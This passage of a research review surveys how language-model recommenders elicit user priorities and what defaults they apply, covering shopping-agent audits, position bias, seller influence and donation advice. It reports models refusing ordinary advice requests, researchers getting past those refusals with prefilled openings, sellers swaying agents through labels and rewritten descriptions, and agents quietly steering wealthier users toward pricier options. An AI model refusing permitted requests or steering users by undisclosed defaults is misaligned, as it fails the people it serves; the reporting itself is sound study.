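The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to suit the user better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when the models had to ask a fixed number of questions (two, four or eight), the extra questions helped on tasks about social situations and hurt on mathematics and science. Asking more questions is therefore not a dependable remedy. These results may not carry over to flats, because choosing how to explain an answer is a different task from choosing an item.

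### When more answers make recommendations worse

Lucas de Carvalho, Benigeri and colleagues (2025), in *A Flash in the Pan*, measured recommendations after each of five questions. In one prompt, they told a language model to ask about the user's tastes. In another, they gave it the conversation so far and asked how likely the user was to want a particular article, film or book. The score was the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a prediction of 80% scored 80 if the user wanted the item and 20 if they didn't. It therefore measures the model's confidence in the right answer rather than how often it picked the right item.

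With the standard prompts, scores changed between the first and fifth questions as follows.

| Items | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 66.0 to 63.0 | 68.9 to 66.4 | 67.2 to 64.6 |
| Films | 70.0 to 66.1 | 68.8 to 68.5 | 66.2 to 67.4 |
| Books | 69.0 to 66.6 | 66.5 to 66.8 | 64.9 to 65.1 |

Scores fell in six of the nine cases. The rise for Claude on films looks real, but the two small rises for books are within the margin of error, as is GPT-4's fall on films. The decline is clearest for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and for articles, where there were only five simulated users. For the newer models on films and books, four more answers seem to have made almost no difference.

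Lucas de Carvalho and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As answers accumulated, the models stayed as good or became better at rejecting unsuitable items, but they became less likely to endorse suitable ones. One possible explanation is that each new detail about a person adds another reason why a given film might not be quite right, which would be a numerical form of hedging.

An assistant that weighed truthful answers correctly should, on average, do no worse with more of them, so the falling scores suggest that the models misused the answers. But some of the later answers may have been noise, because the users were simulated. A language model played each user from a short profile, which for films and books came from a real request on Reddit, and had instructions to answer as briefly as possible. If a question went beyond the profile, the simulator had to make something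 up, where a real person could have added information.

The researchers' method first asked users to name items they liked. Later questions were about those items, such as what the user had enjoyed about *Saltburn*, instead of the user's favourite genre. The recommender also used each new answer to revise its previous estimate. Together, these changes raised average scores after the fifth question by 2.5 to 4.0 points compared with the standard prompts. GPT-4 and Claude now improved slightly over the conversation, while GPT-3.5 still declined.

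The contribution of the questions about specific items is hard to determine. Asking users to name favourites worked better without the follow-up questions about those favourites. Combining both kinds of question with the step that revised the previous estimate brought the average below that of the standard prompts. The full set of changes was the only combination that did better than every individual change. A developer could not safely assume that adopting one of these techniques would improve a chatbot for renters.

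Simulated users can also make conversation look more useful than it is. An earlier study found that recommendations improved from round to round, but it gave the simulated user a list of the films that the system was supposed to find. Lucas de Carvalho and colleagues recreated that set-up and found that in each of the 64 conversations, the user described at least one target film, which the recommender then only had to recognise. For instance, when asked for favourite movie quotes, one user quoted lines from films on the list.

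### Priorities that a model can state but doesn't apply

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), the assistant asked no questions, so poor questions could not explain the results. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then told which flight the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user had a fixed weight for each feature, positive if the user preferred high values and negative if the user preferred low ones, and always chose the flight with the highest weighted sum.

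For comparison, the researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it discards every set under which the user would have chosen a different flight, and it bases its next recommendation on the average of those that remain. This program picked the user's flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random picks would be right a third of the time. After five rounds, three small language models were right 37% or 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%. People who played the assistant were right 47% of the time. One of the small models, Gemma 2 9B, did no better with 30 rounds than with five.

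Qiu and colleagues then asked each model to rate the user's preferences, for example on a scale from 1 (strongly prefers cheap flights) to 5 (strongly prefers expensive ones). They put these ratings into the weighted sum and used the result to choose the flight.

| Model | Right when the model chose | Right when the formula used the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 47% |
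| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |

Except for Qwen, the models had more information about the user than their recommendations reflected. Qiu and colleagues also put the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences directly into Gemma's prompt, but Gemma's own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. When the researchers instead asked Gemma for ratings and applied the formula, the recommendations were right 62% of the time. Learning the user's priorities was therefore not Gemma's only difficulty, because it hardly used them even when they were in its prompt. Tsaknakis and colleagues similarly found that, in conversations, the most common errors on their personalised questions were neglecting a preference that had already come up and applying it only in part.

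These models are old or small, and a stronger one may combine preferences better. Still, the problem may persist, since the commercial models in Lo's 2026 study often recommended strictly dominated listings even though they had the renter's priorities. By contrast, the agent in Ellis and Huang's experiment used past choices about as well as a fitted utility function did. Those choices were between lotteries, which involve only money and probability, and these may be easier to combine than the features of a flat.

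Training can teach a model to use what it learns. Qiu and colleagues trained the three small models to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes in early rounds, which raised the models' accuracy after five rounds to between 68% and 76%. Training on the user's actual choices raised it only to between 53% and 62%. Training on the assistant's guesses may work better because they show what is reasonable to conclude from limited evidence, whereas the correct answer often depends on facts the model cannot yet know. The models also improved on tasks they had not been trained on. Gemma's accuracy, for instance, rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products from an online shop.

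*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined the same models using probes, simple statistical tools that try to read a quantity, such as the user's liking for cheap flights, from a model's internal activity. The probes found estimates of such quantities in both trained versions of Gemma but not in the untrained one. In the version trained on correct answers, the estimates contained more information than the model used in its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues then replaced these estimates with ones from the version trained on the Bayesian assistant. The recommendations improved but remained worse than that version's, so better estimates alone did not account for the whole difference.

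Making the model write down both the estimate and the recommendation is one way to connect them. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to state the weights it attributes to the user and the utility of every candidate film under those weights, then recommend the film with the highest stated utility. A reader can then see whether a bad recommendation came from the weights or from the arithmetic.

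### Advice based on the wrong profile

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that all three problems can occur in one conversation with an AI adviser. The researchers recruited 64 participants and analysed data from 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor and then played that investor in a conversation with the adviser, a small model called Llama-3.1 8B. The story implied three preferences, such as a wish for regular dividends. The adviser asked questions until it had covered a list of topics, which typically took about five minutes.

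On average, the adviser identified 70% of the preferences, while a human expert with the same instructions identified 85%. It nearly equalled the expert for a growth investor and a cautious one. But for a risk-taking investor it identified only 53%, while the expert identified 89%. Random guessing would have identified half. Some participants confused growth stocks, which investors buy for rapid expansion, with value stocks, which they buy because the price looks low. Others contradicted themselves by asking for a sector that rises and falls with the economy and also for stocks that don't. The model also recorded preferences that participants had never expressed, especially when they were unsure or inconsistent.

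The adviser then discussed four stocks with each participant, who ranked them. The researchers compared this ranking with an expert's ranking for the same investor, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The correlation was 0.11 when the adviser had no profile of the investor and 0.31 when it had one. Among participants whose adviser had a profile, it was 0.48 when the profile had most of the preferences right and −0.23 when it did not. A wrong profile may therefore be worse than none, although participants who misunderstood the investor in the first conversation could also have ranked the stocks badly for that reason, and four stocks give only a rough measure.

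Participants rated the adviser with a profile and the one without almost equally on whether it understood their needs. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use an adviser with an outgoing manner than a conscientious one, although their rankings after talking to the outgoing one agreed less with the expert's. They were playing a role, so they had less at stake than real investors, who might check the advice more carefully. Still, Takayanagi and colleagues point out that people without expertise have little to check the advice against. A renter is better placed, since they can easily correct a chatbot that openly says "you told me rent matters most".

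### When a short description is enough

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of film recommendations. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked, and to name five films of each kind. The same people then rated 40 films, half of them chosen at random from popular and less popular titles. A version of PaLM, an early Google language model, ranked the films using only what each person had written. Without special training for the task, it was competitive with collaborative filtering methods that used the named films. These people evidently described their tastes well enough for the model to use without follow-up questions.

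Films may be an easy case. "Slow, thoughtful science fiction" points fairly directly to certain films, and the model already has a great deal of information about them. A renter who asks for "somewhere quiet that isn't too expensive" hasn't said how much rent they would pay for quiet, and the choice between A and C depends on that. Collaborative filtering also had little data, since it normally uses far more than five liked and five disliked films. Still, the result shows that conversation is not always needed, and that a chatbot that starts by asking users for a paragraph in their own words may get much of the information it needs.

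A model can also do well because most people want similar things. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences for flights and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. The untrained language models predicted these choices well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. The researchers attribute this to preferences that are easy to guess, such as preferring cheap flights. Many people also made choices that did not fit the preferences they had just stated. The Bayesian assistant, which discards a set of weights after a single conflicting choice, did worse with these people than the language models trained to imitate it.

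According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Such a rule often works, but it fails for people with unusual priorities. Among the simulated users, the untrained Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its initial assumptions. A chatbot that recommends A to everyone will please the many renters who care most about rent, but a renter who would pay more for quiet could talk to it for a long time without getting a different answer.

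## What models favour when the user states no priorities

A single recommendation of one flat over another can't show whether a chatbot favours low rent or chose that flat for some other reason. Researchers test this by giving a model the same options hundreds of times and varying the details at random. This is easier to do with products such as toothpaste and staplers than with flats.

### Defining a default

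To measure default preferences, a researcher fixes the model, a set of options S and a request q that mentions no priorities. The default for an option x is then:

D(x) = average, over all orders of S, of P(model chooses x | q, S in that order)

The three flats can appear in six orders. If each order is used equally often and the model recommends A in 80% of its answers, D(A) is 0.8. The model's default weights are the weights on rent, commute and quiet that best reproduce its choices across many such sets of flats.

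The definition covers a model's behaviour, whatever the cause. A default might come from the text the model learned from, the tastes of the people who rated its replies, or a guess about the average user. It is also specific to the wording of the question. If a model favours A when someone asks "which flat should I take?" and C when someone asks "where would you live?", it has a default for each question, but neither predicts much about its answer to a third.

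Other causes can produce the same answer, and each calls for a different check.

| Why the chatbot said "take A" | How to check |
|---|---|
| Factual error: it misread the rent of C | Correct the figure, or offer a flat that is better in every way |
| Order: A came first | Put B or C first |
| Average renter: most people would choose A | Compare its choices with those of real renters |
| Commercial interest: a landlord or the chatbot's developer gains if the user takes A | Change who gains, and see whether the recommendation changes too |
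| Default weight: low rent counts heavily | Vary the rents at random, and see how closely the choice follows them |

The average-renter and default-weight explanations can both be true. A model that bases its recommendations on a prediction of what most renters want has default preferences, and these will resemble the average renter's if the prediction is accurate.

### Estimating weights from purchases

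In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what AI shopping agents choose and why. The agent sees a page with eight real products from one category, in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. The prompt says the shopper has given no particular requirements and tells the agent to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The results therefore reflect the model's assumptions about a typical person, and it might choose differently if the prompt left that phrase out.

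The main experiment used eight categories, including fitness watches, toothpaste and washing machines, with 500 pages for each. On every page, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. About two thirds of the new prices fell between 26% below and 35% above the original. They also placed three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few items remained. In a real shop, a well-rated product may also cost more and sit higher on the page, so it is hard to tell from its sales which feature attracted the buyer. Randomising the features removes these correlations, so the effect of each can be measured separately.

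Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model in economics for inferring what matters to a buyer from the choices they make. It gives each product j on a page a score:

Vⱼ = θⱼ + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (rating) + β₃ ln(reviews) + (label effects) + (position effects)

It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

The score is a utility function much like the one for the flats, except that the researchers estimate the weights (the βs) from choices instead of asking for them. They pick the values that make the observed choices most probable. Price enters as a logarithm, so a 10% rise has the same effect on the score for a stapler as for a washing machine. θⱼ accounts for whatever stays constant about a product, such as its brand and description. The formula for P allows for some randomness, so the product with the highest score is the most likely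 choice but not a certain one.

For example, GPT-4.1 had a weight of 8.3 on rating. An extra tenth of a star adds 0.83 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by about 2.3. A product that GPT-4.1 chose 10% of the time would then be chosen about 20% of the time. The model's weight on the logarithm of price was −1.612, so a 67% price increase would cancel the gain.

Such price equivalents are better for comparing models than the weights themselves. If two models make the same trade-offs, the one that chooses more consistently gets larger weights throughout. Dividing one weight by another removes this effect. The August 2025 runs gave these results.

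| Change to a product | Price rise that cancels it: Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a star more | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models favoured cheap, well-rated and much-reviewed products, as most shoppers would. But for the same improvement in rating, GPT-4.1 accepted roughly twice the price increase that the other two did, although all three received the same request. If the models were all estimating a typical shopper's preferences, their estimates differed.

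The models also differed in what they bought when the researchers shuffled only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. No model ever chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. Human customers would probably buy at least a few of each, because people want different things from a stapler. When many people delegate the choice to one model without saying what they want, its default can replace that variety.

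### Mistakes that look like preferences

Allouah and colleagues also tested pages on which the products were identical except that one had a slightly lower price or a slightly higher rating. These pages involved no trade-off, so choosing another product was an error under almost any priorities rather than evidence of a preference. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the product rated a tenth of a star higher in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed in about 15%. Older models did worse. When one product was discounted by 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials.

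The models' explanations suggest that they usually detected the difference but disregarded it. Some dismissed a lower price as a display error or an outdated listing, and others called the gap insignificant. Errors became rarer as the gap grew. Random errors like these make the estimated weights less precise, but they shouldn't create the large differences between models in the table.

### The order of the options

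The order in which options are listed can make a chatbot appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose a chatbot weighs rent, commute and quiet equally, and each flat's score in the logit formula is ten times its total, plus 1.5 if it is listed first. The chatbot would recommend A 71% of the time when A is first, which would look like a strong preference for low rent, and C 66% of the time when C is first, which would look like a preference for quiet. Averaged over all orders, it would recommend the three flats almost equally often.

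The shopping agents behaved somewhat like this. According to the fitted weights, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an agent without a position bias. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row and would choose a product there at least five times as often as the same product in the bottom right corner. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right of the page. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, which is how a chatbot would usually receive three flats. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were 7.5 times as high when it was first in the list as when it was last.

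Telling the models to disregard position only reduced the estimated advantage of the top row, from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who asks for an impartial comparison may therefore get one that still depends on the order of the list.

More recent work finds the same problem but suggests that it depends on how a developer sets up the model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the products. When the agents saw pictures, position decided almost every choice. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models against data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and rank had less effect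 on which ones they opened. Once they had opened listings, position affected the final choice mainly when the model's reasoning effort was set low. A chatbot that reasons at length may therefore be less prone to the bias than the 2025 experiments imply.

The definition of D(x) requires averaging over list orders. This gives a fair measure of a model's default, but it doesn't help an individual renter, who sees one list in one order.

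### What one sentence about price changed

Allouah and colleagues also tested a prompt that stated a priority. It kept the instruction to disregard position and added "The user is price sensitive." A 10% price cut, which had raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 20% under the original prompt, now raised them by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4, 101% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% for GPT-4.1. The shop's endorsement lost nearly all its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

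The fitted weights from September 2025, when the researchers ran both prompts, imply the following price equivalents.

| Model | A tenth of a star: no requirements | A tenth of a star: price sensitive | Top row: no requirements | Top row: price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 3.7% | 105% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 4.8% | 97% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 2.2% | 40% | −3% |

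A five-word sentence about the shopper's sensitivity to price cut the value the models placed on a better rating to about a tenth of its earlier level, or less. Their default was therefore easy to change. But the sentence did not specify how sensitive the shopper was, so each model used its own figure. A tenth of a star still offset a price rise more than twice as large for GPT-4.1 as for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Similarly, a renter who mentions a tight budget would probably move a chatbot towards A, but would not have told it how much quiet to give up for each £100 saved.

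Defaults can also change when the prompt stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave similar results in August and September, but the top row's advantage nearly doubled with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results changed more between that model's preview version and its official release. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, a different desk lamp became the most popular, and a slight bias towards the bottom row became a clear bias towards the top.

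All three models are now old. The same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, later presented the work in a poster that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Its findings match the earlier ones in direction: models choose differently from one another, position affects their choices in ways that vary by model, a sponsored label lowers a product's chances and the shop's endorsement raises them. The exact weights of the 2025 models are best treated as an illustration of the method, since newer models will have their own.

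### Sellers and developers

If a shop's owner tells an assistant to promote a product, the recommendation will change when the sponsor does, whatever the model favours by default. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose ebooks. The researchers had picked some of the books at random to be sponsored. People chose the sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had prominent places in ordinary search results. Because the sponsorship was random, neither the readers' tastes nor the model's defaults could explain the difference. When the researchers later offered one dollar in exchange for the book, those who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep it, so there is no clear sign that they regretted their choice.

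Sellers can also use a model's defaults to influence its choices without the developer's help. In the ACES shop, a sponsored label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 8% or 9%, which suggests that the models penalised advertising. An "Overall Pick" label, which the researchers assigned at random, raised it from 10% to between 20% and 43%, so whoever controls such a label can strongly influence the agent's choice. When an AI assistant rewrote the product description for one seller in each category, that seller's share also grew, by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points depending on the shopping model. Most products gained little, but one mouse pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Neither the product nor the buyer's priorities changed in any of these cases.

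The influence of the developer's own interest is harder to isolate. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, surveyed which products current models recommend in 161 categories. Asked for a coding agent, Anthropic's models tended to favour Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to favour Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. Self-interest could produce this pattern, but so could training each model on more material about its developer's tools, or training it to work inside them, with no intention to steer customers. In 28 of the categories, every model surveyed had the same leading choice. A preference shared by competing developers' models is unlikely to serve any one developer, and may reflect the product's quality or its reputation in the text all the models learned from.

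### Preferences and advice on donations

Shopping choices show what a model does, but they don't separately measure what it favours. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, the UK AI Security Institute's study of donation advice, measured both. It tested five unnamed models from two major developers, using 72 unnamed possible recipients.

The researchers first asked each model which of two recipients had "the most positive impact on the world", testing all 2,556 pairs five times each and alternating the order of the names. They then calculated an Elo score for each recipient, a rating based on wins and losses. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92, so the models were consistent. The models could also sort the names alphabetically when asked, and the alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the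 order of preference.

Then, in fresh conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but the ranking from their advice correlated with those preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91.

The figures are high partly because the study asked nearly the same question twice. It measured "preference" by asking the models about impact, although a judgement about impact is as much a belief about the world as a liking. The $100,000 request then included an instruction to give more to the "more useful" recipients. The $1,000 request is more informative because it didn't mention impact. The winner might have wanted to support a cause close to home, or the hospital that treated a relative, but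 the models' advice followed their ranking by impact almost exactly. This suggests that impact, or something closely related to it, was the default criterion.

In early trials, the models refused so often that the data were unusable. The researchers therefore added the sentence "I understand that this is a subjective decision" to the final prompts, then asked for a reasonable choice anyway. They acknowledge that this may have given the models implicit permission to bring in their own views. The researchers also used prefilled replies, which open with words of agreement. Because a language model writes by continuing a text, such an opening makes it more likely to comply. The researchers inserted the opening themselves for one developer's models and instructed the other developer's models to begin with it. If a reply still contained no valid choice, they repeated the request up to 100 times.

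The correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 thus show which recipient a model names when it has to name one in a single word, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. They don't show how often a person who asks the same question would get a name, and many people would not get one. Without the prefilled openings, one model failed to give a valid answer within 100 attempts in 37% of its trials.

These refusals followed the models' preferences too. The less a model favoured a recipient, the more attempts it took to get an answer about it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83 across the five models. Pairing two unpopular recipients led to more refusals than their separate effects would predict. Three of the models also called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their most favoured quarter of recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving the least favoured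 quarter, where appeals to neutrality were more common. How often a model gives an impartial-sounding reply such as "I can't choose for you" therefore depends partly on what it favours, so declining to answer is not a reliable way for a chatbot to keep its defaults out of a conversation.

The preferences had little effect outside advice. The researchers gave the models reading questions and said a correct answer would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they favoured, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Even for the model with the clearest effect, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but they tested too few cases to detect a small one. They think the preferences are probably associations learned from training data, not goals that the models pursue.

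### Comparison with ordinary people

None of these experiments shows whether a model's default matches what the average person would want. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, but with models from 2024 and earlier, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The study gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the US and to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, and each model did every task 100 times. The tasks left a value judgement open without drawing attention to it, such as choosing between flights with different carbon emissions, cutting a budget, or dividing a donation among places of worship.

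All six models differed significantly from the people in 21 of the 30 tasks, and the models differed significantly from one another in 27. Older and newer models from the same company often differed too. Three quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, which most of the models rarely did. When calculating a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the people added nearly 20% on average. When dividing pupils into study groups, GPT-4o and the people often spread the strongest pupils across groups, while the other five models grouped pupils by ability.

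The count of 21 tasks overstates how far the models were from the average person. Answers from one model vary much less than answers from 100 people, so a significant difference can reflect this lower variation rather than different values. For example, a model that bought from the farmers' market all 100 times would differ significantly from a group that split 75 to 25, even though it agreed with the majority. The fruit basket is stronger evidence because most models went against the majority. But the people were filling in a survey, not spending their own money, so they may have been more generous to local farmers than they would be in a shop.

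The audited models' defaults differed from each other in nearly every task, so they could not all have matched the average person's priorities. A default that did match them would at least suit many users.

### Where to give and what work to do

Models have to fill in even more when users ask large moral questions. In an informal test on May 9, 2026, one person asked two questions of ten configurations of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3. One question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Eight of the ten answers put global health first. Seven drew on the principles, frameworks or organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to help others the most with a given amount of money or time.

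The other question asked which jobs are morally best. The models typically gave no concrete advice when asked this plainly. When the tester added that people disagree and told the model to pick an answer using its best judgement, all ten answers drew on ideas associated with effective altruism, and seven put work on the risks of AI first or second. The models had a default that the plain question did not reveal, as in the donation study, where the researchers needed special prompts to elicit the models' rankings.

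The tester later added a correction saying that the results depended more on wording than they had first appeared to. When a relative of the tester who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would do with some money to give away, the answers showed less influence from effective altruism, though still some. Another person wrote to Gemini as a parent whose child had just been to hospital and who now wanted to do more for others, and a couple of attempts produced nothing resembling the movement's ideas. Other changes made less difference. Questions about Jewish and Muslim giving still brought up highly cost-effective global charities alongside religious ones, and several Chinese models gave similar answers when asked in English.

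Saved instructions and location may have influenced the original answers, since some chatbots can read a user's custom settings even in a private window. But someone who repeated the question about money without any personal settings got the same pattern, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result. Another limit is that the question asked what the model would do with its own money. Someone deciding where to give their own money may get different advice, as the parent's message suggests, because a few details about a person's life can shift the answer even when they state no priority. Testing with questions that leave out such details therefore measures a default that will already have shifted in many real conversations, and it can't show whether a model's defaults replace the user's priorities.

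## Whether missing priorities are filled by the model's own

The argument that a model's defaults take the place of the user's priorities has five premises:

1. No option is best on every attribute.
2. A definite choice therefore depends on how much each attribute counts.
3. The user has not said how much each attribute counts.
4. The system therefore supplies the weights.
5. The system's weights may differ from the user's.

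If all five hold, a recommendation may serve the model's defaults instead of the user's priorities.

Suppose a chatbot compares the three flats with weights of 0.5 on rent, 0.3 on the commute and 0.2 on quiet. The renter would swap the weights on rent and quiet, but hasn't told the chatbot.

| Flat | Score with the chatbot's weights | Score with the renter's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.52 |
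| B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.655 |

The chatbot recommends A, which is the worst of the three by the renter's weights. By those weights, A scores 0.135 lower than C, although the chatbot's ranking and the renter's use the same ratings.

### Recommending a flat to a stranger

A chatbot that knows nothing about a renter's weights can still reason about what they might be. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, treat a person's utility function as a random draw from a known distribution, which a system could estimate from similar people. The distribution that a system starts with, before the person has revealed anything, is called the prior. With the additive formula, the expected utility of a flat under the prior is:

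E[U(x)] = E[Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)] = Σ E[wᵢ] vᵢ(x)

The ratings vᵢ(x) are known, so only the weights need averaging. A system that maximises expected utility therefore ranks the flats as if every stranger had the prior's mean weights, however widely the weights vary. The Bayesian assistant in the flight experiments works the same way. If the user answers a question, the distribution and its means change.

Suppose half of all renters have the chatbot's weights from the table and half have the quiet-loving renter's. The mean weights are 0.35 on rent, 0.3 on the commute and 0.35 on quiet. With these weights, A scores 0.58, C 0.5575 and B 0.55, so the system should recommend A to everyone. Half of the renters lose nothing and the other half lose 0.135 each, an average loss of 0.0675. But if fewer than three sevenths of renters have the chatbot's rent-heavy weights, C scores higher than A. Other renters'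 preferences can therefore change the recommendation to a silent renter.

Averaging also favours compromises. A fourth flat rated 0.6 on all three attributes would score 0.6 for every renter, beating A's average of 0.58. It would then be the best recommendation to a stranger, even though everyone in the population would prefer either A or C.

Boutilier (2003) points out that decisions based on an average over possible utility functions also depend on how those functions are scaled. For example, doubling all of the quiet-loving renter's scores changes none of that renter's choices, but it raises the averages to 0.84 for A, 0.825 for B and 0.885 for C, so the system would now recommend C. Making each renter's weights add up to 1 avoids this by assuming that every renter has equally much at stake. The designer makes this judgement about how to compare people before hearing from any renter.

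Some systems do start from a prior of this kind. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes one that learns in advance how preferences go together across a population and starts from that pattern with each new user. Its initial weights estimate what users want, but the estimate can be wrong for the person asking. An ordinary chatbot has no explicit prior like this, and the formula shows only what it should do if it had one.

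### Choices that need no exact weights

The first premise supports the second less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a flat D is rated 0.8 for low rent, 0.6 for a short commute and 0.7 for quiet. A is cheaper, B is closer to work and C is quieter, but D has the highest overall score with both the chatbot's weights (0.72) and the quiet-loving renter's (0.69). Another flat beats it only if a renter puts a large share of the weight on one attribute. With D on the list, the chatbot could give a definite answer that suits most renters without knowing their exact weights.

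The same applies to the original three flats if the renter reveals a little about their priorities. Flat A is best for anyone who gives rent more than about 55% of the weight, however they divide the rest. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, "an optimal decision can usually be made without full knowledge" of a user's preferences. The method in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) asks about weights only to narrow the efficient frontier, the set of options that could still be best. The second premise is therefore true only of hard choices, where different plausible weights favour different options.

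### Priorities that the user never stated

People can reveal their priorities without stating them, and a system can infer those priorities without an explicit preference model. The language model trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant is an example. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a particular prior about the user's preferences into its internal activity, its recommendations partly shifted to match. The model had no list of weights for a user to read, but the information it used came from the user's choices, so a lack of explicit weights doesn't show that a model is using its own priorities.

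Inference can also go wrong in a way users are unlikely to notice. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to personal information about 32 invented users, including emails and details of their finances, jobs and health. Each user made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents chose from a fixed list of 200 options. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, whose recommended flights cost an average of $198 more for wealthy users than for poor ones.

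This may serve wealthy travellers well, since they may well prefer a better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the users would be worse off. But some of the gap remained when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was only about $20. The agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford. A numerical price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, perhaps because it leaves less to interpret.

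For the renter, a model might similarly infer that someone with a good salary doesn't care much about rent. That confuses the renter's situation with their priorities, since a well-paid person may be saving for something else. The weights in this case are the model's guess about people like the user, rather than the user's own weights or a fixed default.

Conversation doesn't reliably supply the missing weights either. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models as shopping assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them did well when given the user's full preferences, but none did as well when it had to learn them through conversation. The simulated users developed some of their preferences as they talked. A renter who has never thought about what quiet is worth may not yet have a weight for the chatbot to get wrong, and a default could then influence the priorities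 the renter goes on to form.

### Answers with no weights behind them

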